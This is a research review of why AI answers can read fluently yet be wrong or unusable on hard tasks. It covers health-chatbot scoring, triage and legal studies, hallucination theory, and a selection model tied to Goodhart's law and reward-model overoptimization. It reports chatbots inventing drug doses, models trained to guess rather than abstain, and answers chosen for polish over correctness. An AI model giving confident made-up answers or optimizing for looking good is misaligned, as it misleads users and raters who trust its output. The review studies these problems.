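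Low scores can still point to a real problem. A parent who searches for "Pneumonia symptoms among newborns" may well be looking at a sick baby, and a list of symptoms is less useful without a line about when to call a doctor. None of the five teams separated the effect of the prompt from that of the chatbot. To do so, they would have had to ask for an explanation in one prompt and a plan in another, and give both answers to the same raters.

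### When one checklist item decides the score

PEMAT has only seven items for actionability, and raters leave out any that don't apply. A score of 60% can therefore only mean three items out of five, and 75% can only mean three out of four. In the diabetes study, Claude scored exactly 60% on all 124 questions and ERNIE Bot scored 75% on nearly all of them. Both chatbots probably satisfied three items, and ERNIE Bot passed the threshold because the raters judged that one fewer item applied. (The published figures are averages over six experts, so this is an inference from the arithmetic.)

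The wording of the items shows how this could happen. The first three require the material to name at least one action, address the reader directly and break the action into explicit steps. Others require a tangible tool, such as a menu planner or checklist, and visual aids wherever they would make the instructions easier to follow. A plain-text answer that meets the first three but has no checklist or picture scores three out of five. If the rater decides that a picture would not have helped, that item is not counted and the answer scores three out of four.

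A single item could also account for the gap between the median of 60% for esophageal cancer and the 80% for the best chatbots on lung injury. PEMAT scores therefore depend partly on format, and small differences around the 70% threshold mean little. The child mortality result is more robust, because an answer that scores zero doesn't even name an action.

PEMAT does not measure accuracy, so unsound advice can still score highly. Xu and colleagues checked the lung injury answers separately for faults. ChatGPT and DeepSeek, the two chatbots that scored 80% for actionability, each gave 9 answers out of 20 with at least one fault. Across all three chatbots, just over half of the faults were omissions, but a quarter were made-up information, including drug doses with no evidence behind them.

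### Good information that people couldn't use

Trials can test what people do with a text, while checklists describe the text itself. Bangor University, a partner in an Oxford-led trial published in *Nature Medicine*, reports that nearly 1,300 people worked online through scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother constantly exhausted and out of breath. They had to identify what might be wrong and choose a next step, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. One group used a language model, while a control group relied on other sources, such as web searches or their own judgement.

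The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time. People using the models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases and made no better decisions than the control group.

The researchers found that users often didn't know which details to give the model, that small changes in wording produced very different answers, and that the replies mixed good and bad advice that users struggled to tell apart. Only the last problem is a clear case of readable text not helping its reader. The first arises before the model writes anything, so the drop from 94.9% doesn't measure the harm done by the writing alone. The participants were also acting out scenarios, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or ask more questions.

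*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots advise patients on what care they need and how soon, gives an example of a mixed reply to a user who reports dizziness. The user's next step should be to answer a question that would settle how urgent the problem is, but the chatbot asks it only at the end, after a good deal of relevant medical content. A dizzy person could easily stop reading before then. The paper also cites a poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, that found 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

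But a reply with several possible next steps can be appropriate. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared prose answers with answers restricted to a single letter for the level of urgency. The prose answers scored worse, but three fifths of them were conditional plans, and a third asked the patient something. In one scenario, a patient with no meter at hand had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. A model recommended that the patient be seen that day and listed the signs that would make it an emergency. A clinician who audited the answers judged this appropriate.

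Both papers say that a good reply may have to ask for more information, but they warn of opposite risks. A reply can bury its one important step among others, and a scoring system that expects one level of urgency can penalise a sensible plan. A conditional plan is useful if the patient can check the conditions at home. Someone without a ketone meter can act on "go to hospital if you start vomiting", but not on "go if your ketones are high".

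### Knowing the law and writing a judgment

Legal work also ends in a decision someone has to carry out. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The exam has a 50-question multiple-choice test and a written part that gives candidates 120 minutes to analyse a case. The models had one attempt and the same time limits as human candidates, and the official committee marked their work.

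When a system looked up laws and past rulings for the models, GPT-4.1 answered 74% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, answered 70%. Claude 4 Sonnet ran out of time after 30 questions and got 20 of them right. The committee thought a person with access to all the legislation would have scored perfectly. The models did better on procedural checks. In a separate set of 101 cases, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the public body had received notice of the appeal.

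None of the models passed the written part. Good prose would not have been enough, because the marking scheme, which Karp and colleagues took from the committee's documents, gives legal language, vocabulary, clarity and general style a combined 10 points out of 100. It gives 30 points for using the right legal provisions, 30 for connecting the facts to a conclusion, 20 for the structure of the judgment and 10 for a ruling that is complete, enforceable and justified.

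The models' weaknesses included citing the wrong provisions and arguing badly, so many of their failures involved correctness as well as usefulness. An AI grader often disagreed with the committee's marks. The models date from 2025, and newer ones might do better. Still, the result shows that a score on factual questions can be a poor guide to whether a model can apply the same law to a case.

### Feedback that authors can act on

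An obvious test of whether comments on a draft are useful is whether the author changes anything. In *GOODPOINT* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 13 researchers, mostly PhD students, judged AI feedback on their own papers. They recorded whether they agreed with each comment and what they would do about it, and rated how specific and helpful it was. A comment counted as actionable if the author would revise the paper or take up the point in future work. Unlike PEMAT's items, which describe only the text, this standard depends on what the author decides to do.

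Google's Gemini-3-flash averaged 4.42 out of 5 for specificity but 3.40 for helpfulness. Authors agreed with 47 of its 65 comments but would act on only 37, so there were at least ten comments they agreed with but would not act on. The small open model Qwen3-8B was much vaguer, averaging 2.89 for specificity, and authors would act on 32% of its comments. One author complained that a comment was too vague to judge whether it was valid.

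Mun and colleagues then trained the small model on comments from human reviewers that authors had accepted and acted on. The specificity of its comments rose to 3.50, and their helpfulness rose from 2.25 to 2.77. The share of comments that authors would act on rose to 40%, but with so few comments, that increase was not statistically significant. Specific feedback can also be unhelpful. Authors more often replied that their paper already covered the point when the comment came from AI than when it came from a human reviewer.

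### Research ideas before and after the work

A research idea can look good on paper and fail when someone tries it. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how often this happens to AI-generated ideas. The study used proposals for research on language models that experts had already scored in an earlier study, some written by human experts and others generated by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team randomly assigned one idea each to 43 researchers, 19 from humans and 24 from the AI, without telling them the source.

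The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project received four or five reviews. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

| Score | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
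|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 and 4.9 | 5.8 and 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 and 4.5 | 5.7 and 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 and 4.8 | 6.0 and 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 and 4.0 | 5.4 and 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the work, but lower on all four after it. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure. It is less certain that they ended up worse, because none of the final differences was significant when each idea had one average score. Some were significant when Si and colleagues counted every review separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

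Reviewers who saw only a proposal had to guess whether the method would work, and some said their enthusiasm depended on good results. Nearly all reviewers who had the results took them into account, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI proposals gained credit for plans that were hard to carry out. One included a plan for native speakers and cultural experts to judge the model's output, which an early reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who ran the project replaced them with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer counted that as a weakness. Researchers made the same kind of change to six AI ideas and no human ones, but leaving those six out did not alter the main result.

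Nobody scored how well the proposals read, so the study can't show that fluent writing raised the early scores. The ideas also came from a 2024 model and mostly concerned new ways of prompting, a narrow area of research. For most measures, an idea's score before the work was only weakly correlated with its score afterwards. For excitement about the AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so the proposals that reviewers found most exciting tended to get lower excitement scores than the others after the work.

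## Why would fluency and correctness separate on hard tasks?

Choosing which AI ideas to pursue by their excitement scores would have tended to favour the ones that turned out worse. The same could happen when people or reward models choose answers by how good they look. Researchers have proposed several reasons why this would be a bigger problem on hard tasks. Some concern what a language model can learn and others how people train and score it, and they don't all predict the same pattern.

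### Grammar is everywhere, rare facts are not

Training data contains examples of grammar in every sentence but mentions any particular obscure fact in only a few. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of an early language model trained on different amounts of text. Between 10 million and 100 million words were enough for the model to learn most of the features of syntax and meaning tested, but commonsense knowledge took far more. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how many training documents mention the subject, although letting the model look up documents weakens that dependence.

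*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason. It treats writing as a harder version of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, and proves that a model's error rate when it writes is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting. A model can learn to reject "Greatings" because spelling follows patterns, but memorising a thousand birthdays doesn't help it guess another, because birthdays follow none. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different well-formed date in each of three attempts, and all three were wrong.

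Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often this should happen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many never appear, much as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once probably has many still to see. The result applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and to models before further training. They point out that a program could avoid such errors by answering a fixed list of questions and replying "I don't know" to all others.

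Long reasoning can also separate fluency from correctness, even when it involves no rare facts. Suppose each step of a solution has a 98% chance of being right and mistakes are independent. A 5-step solution would be right 90% of the time and a 50-step solution only 36% of the time, but the fiftieth step could read as smoothly as the fifth. Real models can catch some of their mistakes, so their accuracy may fall more slowly. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the related model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right.

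All of this would make correctness fall while fluency stays flat. It gives no reason for fluency to rise.

### Fluency scores with no room left

Fluency scores can also stay flat because they have reached the top of the scale. If an easy answer deserves 5.4 and a hard one 5.0 on a scale that ends at 5, both get a 5 and the difference disappears. In the human ratings that Lim and colleagues analysed, 55.6% of machine-translated sentences got the maximum fluency score, as did 63.5% of sentences in a collection of translations by learners. Even more sentences got the maximum accuracy score in both sets (58.4% and 70.6%), so the ceiling effect isn't unique to fluency. This effect is a fault in the measurement, and a finer scale might show that the writing does get worse on hard tasks.

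### Harder questions draw longer answers

*The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) found that a small reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, wrote more on problems that were harder for it. Wrong answers also tend to be longer than right ones. On the MATH set of mathematics problems, both models in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) averaged more than 6,000 tokens when wrong and fewer than 3,000 when right. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found the same tendency in nearly every model it covered.

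*ShorterBetter* (2025) compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem and found that the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one small model and 5,910 for another. The difference in length therefore isn't only due to hard problems drawing both long answers and wrong ones. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) suggests how uncertainty could make short answers longer. When a model was uncertain, no informative word stood out among the likely next words, so it began with a safe opening, such as repeating the question, and then needed more words to finish.

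A rater or scoring rule that rewards length, as the Skill Automation Feasibility Index did, could therefore give higher scores on the tasks where models go wrong more often. That would produce the strongest of the three patterns, in which the score rises while usefulness falls. But much of the extra length is in the working, which many chatbots hide or summarise, and the working behind wrong answers isn't especially smooth. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that hedges and words such as "alternatively" and "however" were more common in wrong responses than in right responses to the same question, so a reader who saw them would have some warning.

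Formatting doesn't reliably make an answer easier to use, either. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) searched real conversations for signs that users were struggling. In conversations about finance, users repeated their requests more often when answers had heavier formatting, and slightly less often when answers were longer.

### Tests and training that reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and subtracting 9 points for each mistake. A guess with an 80% chance of being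 right would lose a point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1).

Rewards during training can have the same effect as the tests. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that standard reinforcement finetuning, which improves a model's reasoning by rewarding good answers, could cut refusals by more than 80%, so models confidently answered mathematics problems that had no answer. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training, models largely went back to refusing them, with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones. *KARL* (2026) reports that simple right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. Awarding 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer could instead make the model abstain so often that it stopped learning.

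Reasoning models seem especially prone to answering when they shouldn't. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning training made models more accurate but worse at abstaining, and that larger models were no better at abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than versions trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning models wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones.

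Developers can overcome this pressure, and some now have. In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a benchmark of difficult factual questions that adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores refusals. The best models scored only slightly above 0, where the maximum is 100. On the harder version from October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has one of the lowest hallucination rates. When it doesn't give a fully correct answer, it gives a wrong one only 4% of the time. But a model can also get a low rate by refusing to answer nearly every question, which may be how the tiny model LFM3-1.7B achieves 8%.

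### Raters who see less of the substance

The last cause is that readers may find it harder to tell whether an answer is correct on hard questions, where errors are more common. This could explain why people in the survey by Zhou and colleagues did not reject answers more often when the questions were hard.

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) offers a theory of why plausible errors are hard to spot. In it, a user chooses between a system that has access to the truth and one that doesn't, and can't always tell which is which. The system without access is chosen most often if it gives each answer as frequently as the truthful system does. For example, if half of the true diagnoses are flu, half of the invented ones will be flu too. Both systems then produce the same overall mix of answers, so the user can tell them apart only by checking answers against the facts of each case.

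### Choosing the best-looking of 16 answers

A simple calculation shows what happens when a rater who can't see correctness well has to choose. Suppose a language model writes 16 answers to one question and the rater picks the one she scores highest. Her score for an answer is

R = F + sC + noise

where F is the answer's fluency, C is its correctness, and s is how well she can see correctness. The noise stands for everything else that affects her score, such as her mood, and is unrelated to F and C. All three have a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so an answer with C = 0 is as correct as the average of the candidates for that question. Suppose also that F and C have a correlation of −0.4, meaning that the more fluent candidates tend to be less correct.

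Because the variances are 1, the covariance of F and C is also −0.4. The quantities needed are

variance of R = 1 + s² + 1 + 2s × (−0.4) = 2 + s² − 0.8s

covariance of F and R = 1 − 0.4s

covariance of C and R = s − 0.4

The highest of 16 normally distributed scores is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen answer's expected gain in fluency is 1.766 times the covariance of F and R, divided by the standard deviation of R. The expected gain in correctness is given by the same formula, with C in place of F.

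For an easy task, let s = 2. The variance of R is 2 + 4 − 1.6 = 4.4, so its standard deviation is 2.098. The covariances are 0.2 for fluency and 1.6 for correctness. The chosen answer gains 1.766 × 0.2 ÷ 2.098 = 0.17 in fluency and 1.766 × 1.6 ÷ 2.098 = 1.35 in correctness. Choosing works well here because it makes the answer much more correct and slightly more fluent.

On a hard task, let s = 0.3. The variance of R is 2 + 0.09 − 0.24 = 1.85, so its standard deviation is 1.360. The covariance for fluency is now 0.88, which gives a gain of 1.14. The covariance for correctness is −0.1, which gives a loss of 0.13, so the rater does slightly worse on correctness than if they had picked an answer at random.

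If F and C are uncorrelated, the variance of R becomes 2 + s² and the covariances become 1 and s. The table gives the gains for this case and for a correlation of 0.4.

| Correlation of F and C | Gain in fluency, easy and hard task | Gain in correctness, easy and hard task |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.17 and 1.14 | 1.35 and −0.13 |
| 0 | 0.72 and 1.22 | 1.44 and 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 1.15 and 1.30 | 1.54 and 0.81 |

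In every row, choosing raises fluency more on the hard task than on the easy one, and raises correctness less. So low visibility alone is enough to make the chosen answers look better than they are. Correctness falls only in the row with a negative correlation, and only because s is below 0.4.

Correctness can fall outright only if there is a trade-off, in which whatever else the rater rewards tends to come with being wrong. This holds even without the bell curves. If fluency and noise are unrelated to correctness, and the rater gives correctness any positive weight, a more correct candidate is always at least as likely to be picked as a less correct one, so on average the pick is at least as correct as a random candidate.

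### When is a trade-off plausible?

Translation provides the best evidence. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a translation system that is as accurate as possible will almost never also be perfectly natural. For example, the teacher in the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" is a woman. "My teacher is nice" loses that detail, but "My female teacher is nice" sounds odd. In a 2024 translation contest, accuracy and fluency rose together among the weaker systems but moved in opposite directions among the best. In a simulation, Lim and colleagues found a stronger trade-off when they kept only the best 10% of candidate translations.

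This evidence does not fit the selection model well, because most candidates are poor on a hard task. If hard tasks resemble the weaker translation systems, fluency and correctness may be positively correlated, and wrong answers may also read badly. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* found hesitant wording in wrong responses, which supports this possibility. Lim and colleagues expected stronger trade-offs on rarer sentences, which might be harder to translate, but human ratings did not support the prediction.

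A trade-off between fluency and correctness is more likely when the right answer is awkward to read. "Take one tablet twice a day" reads more smoothly than instructions that list exceptions for kidney disease, body weight and other medicines. Someone who can't judge whether the exceptions matter may well prefer the short version. There is little reason to expect any correlation between fluency and correctness for a date or the result of a sum, because a wrong number reads as smoothly as the right one.

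The result also depends on the rater giving fluency the same weight on easy and hard tasks. If she realised that she couldn't judge the content and halved the weight she gave to fluency, the covariance of C and R on the hard task would be 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and correctness would rise by 0.16 instead of falling. A ceiling on real fluency would help in the same way, because if all the answers read equally well, only content and noise can affect her choice. The proposed causes can therefore work against one another.

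The number of candidates matters less. With 4 answers instead of 16, the multiplier drops from 1.766 to about 1.03, which makes every gain and loss smaller but doesn't change its sign. Gains are relative to the average candidate for the same question, and that average is already lower on hard tasks. The correlation of −0.4 is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for chatbot answers at several levels of difficulty.

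### Goodhart's law

The selection model is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

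*Embedded Agency* (2019) cites four ways a measure can fail to track its goal. In regressional Goodhart, the measure correlates only imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, strong selection reaches unusual cases where the old correlation no longer holds. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative, for example by padding an answer because good answers are often long. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal exploits the measure, much like an ignorant system that copies the pattern of truthful answers to be chosen.

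With zero correlation, the selection model is purely regressional. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a measure that equals the goal plus independent, normally distributed noise. For each extra point on the measure, the goal is expected to rise by

variance of the goal ÷ (variance of the goal + variance of the noise)

Dividing R by s puts the rating in the same units as correctness and gives fluency and noise a combined variance of 2 ÷ s². Each extra point of the rescaled rating adds 0.67 of a point of correctness on the easy task and 0.04 on the hard task. This gain can't be negative, so in this setting correctness always rises with the rating. In their experiments with reward models, Gao and colleagues saw the true score rise and then fall, so they concluded that either the noise had a different shape or another kind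 of Goodhart effect was involved.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error in the measure to depend on the goal, as it does when fluency and correctness trade off. For normal distributions, they prove that the goal keeps rising as selection becomes stricter if its variance is larger than the error's. They call this benign Goodhart because the goal still improves even though the correlation between measure and goal approaches zero among the top scores. The easy task meets their condition, since the error has a variance of 2 ÷ 2² = 0.5 and correctness has a variance of 1. On the hard task, the error has a variance of about 22, so the guarantee does not apply. By the same algebra, correctness then falls without limit as selection becomes stricter, which matches their definition of strong Goodhart.

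Extreme errors can also cause harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if a few candidates score far above their merit, strict selection mostly picks them, and the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal among the top scores. This can happen even if the errors are independent of the goal. In that case, correctness falls from an earlier peak as selection gets stricter, though not below that of the average candidate. By their estimate, even a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.9 can become counterproductive if it is used to pick fewer than about the top 49%.

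### How data can imitate a trade-off

A study can find a weak or negative link between fluency and correctness without any of these mechanisms. One reason is range restriction, in which a correlation shrinks because the data cover only a narrow range. Suppose ratings and correctness correlate at 0.6 across all answers. If a test of hard tasks includes only answers from leading models, and those answers' ratings are half as spread out, the correlation drops to 0.35 even though the raters are no worse at judging answers.

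Filtering can even create a negative correlation. If a developer has 100 answers, with 25 in each combination of fluent or clumsy and right or wrong, fluency and correctness are unrelated. If the developer then discards the 25 that are both clumsy and wrong, all the remaining clumsy answers are right, but only half of the fluent ones are. Anyone who sees only the filtered set would conclude that fluent answers are less trustworthy.

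Pooling easy and hard tasks can have the same effect. In the invented figures below, polished answers are right more often than plain ones on both kinds of task, but polished answers are more common on hard tasks.

| Tasks | Polished answers that are right | Plain answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 of 20 (95%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Hard | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All | 51 of 100 (51%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

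In the bottom row, polish appears to be a bad sign, although it is a good sign within each group. This is Simpson's paradox again, but in the opposite direction to the translation result from Lim and colleagues. To avoid both errors, researchers have to compare several answers to the same question, as *ShorterBetter* did for length, and keep the bad answers in the data.

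## Why do human raters accept fluent answers that are wrong?

The selection model assumes that raters give credit for fluency and judge correctness poorly on hard tasks. In experiments, people tend to trust text that is easy to read, confident or long, but there is much less evidence on whether these qualities influence them more when the task is hard.

### Easy to read, easy to believe

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easily a person takes in information. It depends on the reader and the typeface as well as the writing, so it is broader than the fluency of a text. Repetition, clear print and rhyme increase it, and people often treat the feeling of ease as a sign that a statement is true.

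In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied only the colour of the letters. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The students judged statements true more often when the letters were blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, than when they were green, yellow or light blue. The effect was small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, which Dechêne and colleagues put at 0.49 in a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies.

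Ease of reading can also affect how willing people are to act. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which people read exercise instructions in a clear or an unclear font. Those with the unclear font thought the exercise would take more time and skill, and they were less willing to do it. In another experiment in the review, people judged rhyming sayings more accurate than versions that didn't rhyme.

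*Processing of veracity cues* (2025) points out that there is less evidence on clear print than on repetition, and researchers disagree about a closely related effect. People often expect to remember words better if the words are easy to read, but *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically* (2020) lists several studies that did not support this. In one, people read a word aloud faster after a brief preview of it, but they expected to remember it better only if the preview was easy to notice. Their beliefs about ease may therefore have mattered more than the ease itself. These experiments concerned memory, so they don't overturn the finding about truth, but they are a reason not to assume that fluency affects judgment automatically.

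People can also learn to associate ease of processing with falsehood. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught participants to do this, though it was harder with repeated statements than with high-contrast ones. A person might likewise stop trusting polish in AI answers, but only if she keeps finding mistakes in polished ones.

### Clumsy translations and misleading ones

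Machine translation allows a more direct test, because a translation can read badly and keep most of the meaning, or read well and lose it. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, asked 89 people to read five machine translations of news passages and rate their trust in the system as they went. The first three translations and the last were good. The fourth was good for one group, clumsy for another, and smooth but misleading for a third. After each translation, the researchers showed readers a human version so they could see what the passage really said.

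Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation and recovered after the good one that followed. After the misleading translation it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group. Readers' trust in the misleading translation itself also didn't fall when they saw the human version.

The clumsy translation was so hard to follow that half of its readers got a simple question about its meaning wrong, so they had a practical reason to dislike it. Readers of the misleading translation may not have noticed that the human version said something different, and Martindale and Carpuat didn't test whether they had understood it. Each group saw only one example of its kind of error, and nobody lost anything by trusting a bad translation. The study is better evidence that readers react to clumsiness than that they don't care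 about accuracy.

Smooth but misleading translations were rare in 2016. They made up about 1% of the translated segments (434 of 43,911) in that year's contest, which supplied the examples. Today's language models write few clumsy sentences, so readers have largely lost the cue that made trust fall in this experiment.

### When both versions read well

In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked at what readers do when two versions are both readable but one leaves out more. They recruited 306 people, almost all native English speakers, to try a mock translation website called TransLingo. Each person saw one of four combinations of two kinds of source text and two kinds of output.

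The simple sources were two stories that ChatGPT-4 had written for primary school children, with sentences averaging 15 words. The complex sources were two passages from a nineteenth-century English translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words. ChatGPT-4 made the readable version by paraphrasing each source to be easy to read. A researcher then made the faithful version by revising that paraphrase, restoring content that ChatGPT-4 had simplified or dropped.

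Participants believed that TransLingo had translated the text into Chinese and back into English. They saw the English source, the Chinese and the final English in separate panels, and rated the quality of the final English "compared to the original source text" from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings and two measurements of the texts. The gain in reading ease is the rise in the Flesch score from the source to the final English. Word overlap is the proportion of all the distinct content words in these two texts that appear in both.

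| Source and version | Gain in reading ease | Word overlap with source | Average quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, readable | 14.1 | 0.38 | 5.27 |
| Simple, faithful | 4.8 | 0.71 | 5.85 |
| Complex, readable | 70.4 | 0.14 | 5.21 |
| Complex, faithful | 56.4 | 0.45 | 5.23 |

The faithful versions of the stories scored 0.58 points higher than the readable ones (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.92). For the Aurelius passages, the difference was 0.02 (−0.38 to 0.41). The preference appeared in both stories but in neither Aurelius passage. Ratings of trust in TransLingo followed the same pattern.

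Raters' preference for the faithful version disappeared on the complex texts, with no clear preference for the readable version in its place. Their ratings therefore no longer showed which version had kept more of the source, though the interval is wide enough to allow a modest preference in either direction. The experiment doesn't support the strongest pattern, in which scores rise as usefulness falls, because that would require raters to prefer the less faithful version.

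People had about as much evidence of a difference on screen for the complex texts as for the stories. The gap in word overlap between the two versions was 0.31 for Aurelius and 0.34 for the stories, and the gaps were larger for Aurelius on automatic measures of similarity in meaning and translation quality.

The readable version didn't win even though its reading-ease score was 14 points higher, so participants probably didn't judge by ease of reading alone, as they might have if they found Aurelius too hard to compare line by line. Its greater ease may have offset its loss of faithfulness, or participants may have noticed neither difference. Some may have thought a plainer Aurelius was worth the lost detail, which would be a matter of taste and not a mistake. A single rating of overall quality can't separate these possibilities, and Mao and colleagues did not measure them in other ways.

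The comparison between the readable and faithful versions is also weaker than a fully randomised one, because Mao and colleagues tested them in separate periods between August 2023 and February 2025, while people were getting used to AI. With two texts of each kind, the study can't separate complexity from genre, length or old-fashioned style.

### Confident wording

Raters can also take confidence as a sign of accuracy. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or as if unfamiliar with the subject. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully marked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

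The crowdworkers generally missed factual errors, missing more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that a model had written for a different question. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although they were told to judge the facts without regard to the question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression of an answer and let it influence every score they give. If so, asking raters to score fluency and correctness separately won't fully keep fluency from affecting the correctness score. The models date from 2023, but the finding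 is about the raters, who may not have changed as much.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions with the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", but not the answer. Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They saw half of the questions in English and half in French, German or Japanese.

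When a reply opened with strong certainty, readers relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. Polite hedges are common in Japanese, so readers may take them less seriously as warnings. Raters who speak different languages may therefore accept different numbers of wrong answers even if the answers are equally good.

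Rathi and colleagues combined these rates with a separate test of how often the models were wrong when they sounded certain. GPT-4o's confident answers to multiple-choice questions were wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% in Japanese. Multiplying these error rates by the reliance rates gives an estimated 7.5% chance in English, and 11.7% in Japanese, that a user would rely on a wrong answer when the model sounded certain. The estimates depend on people treating those answers as they treated the geography openings. In real use they would see the whole answer, which could make them more or less suspicious.

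### Longer explanations

The length of an explanation can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. To measure how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% for guessing. People scored about 59% or 60% with the models' usual explanations, while the models' own internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78%. Those probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that people did not get from the explanations.

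The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Some answers came with no explanation, only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference too small to show that the explanations made them worse.

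People were less confident in an answer when its explanation began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Relying on wording was therefore reasonable in itself, but it misled people because the usual explanations sounded much the same whether the model was likely to be right or wrong.

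Neither study of confident wording compared easy questions with hard ones, so they don't show that a confident tone is more persuasive on hard tasks. Even if it is equally persuasive on both, it could do more harm on hard tasks, because more of the answers people accept would be wrong. Suppose people accept 70% of confident answers regardless of difficulty, and 10% of the accepted answers are wrong on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. Out of 100 confident answers to each kind of question, they would accept 7 wrong answers to the easy questions and 35 to the hard ones.

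### Do people forgive failures on hard tasks?

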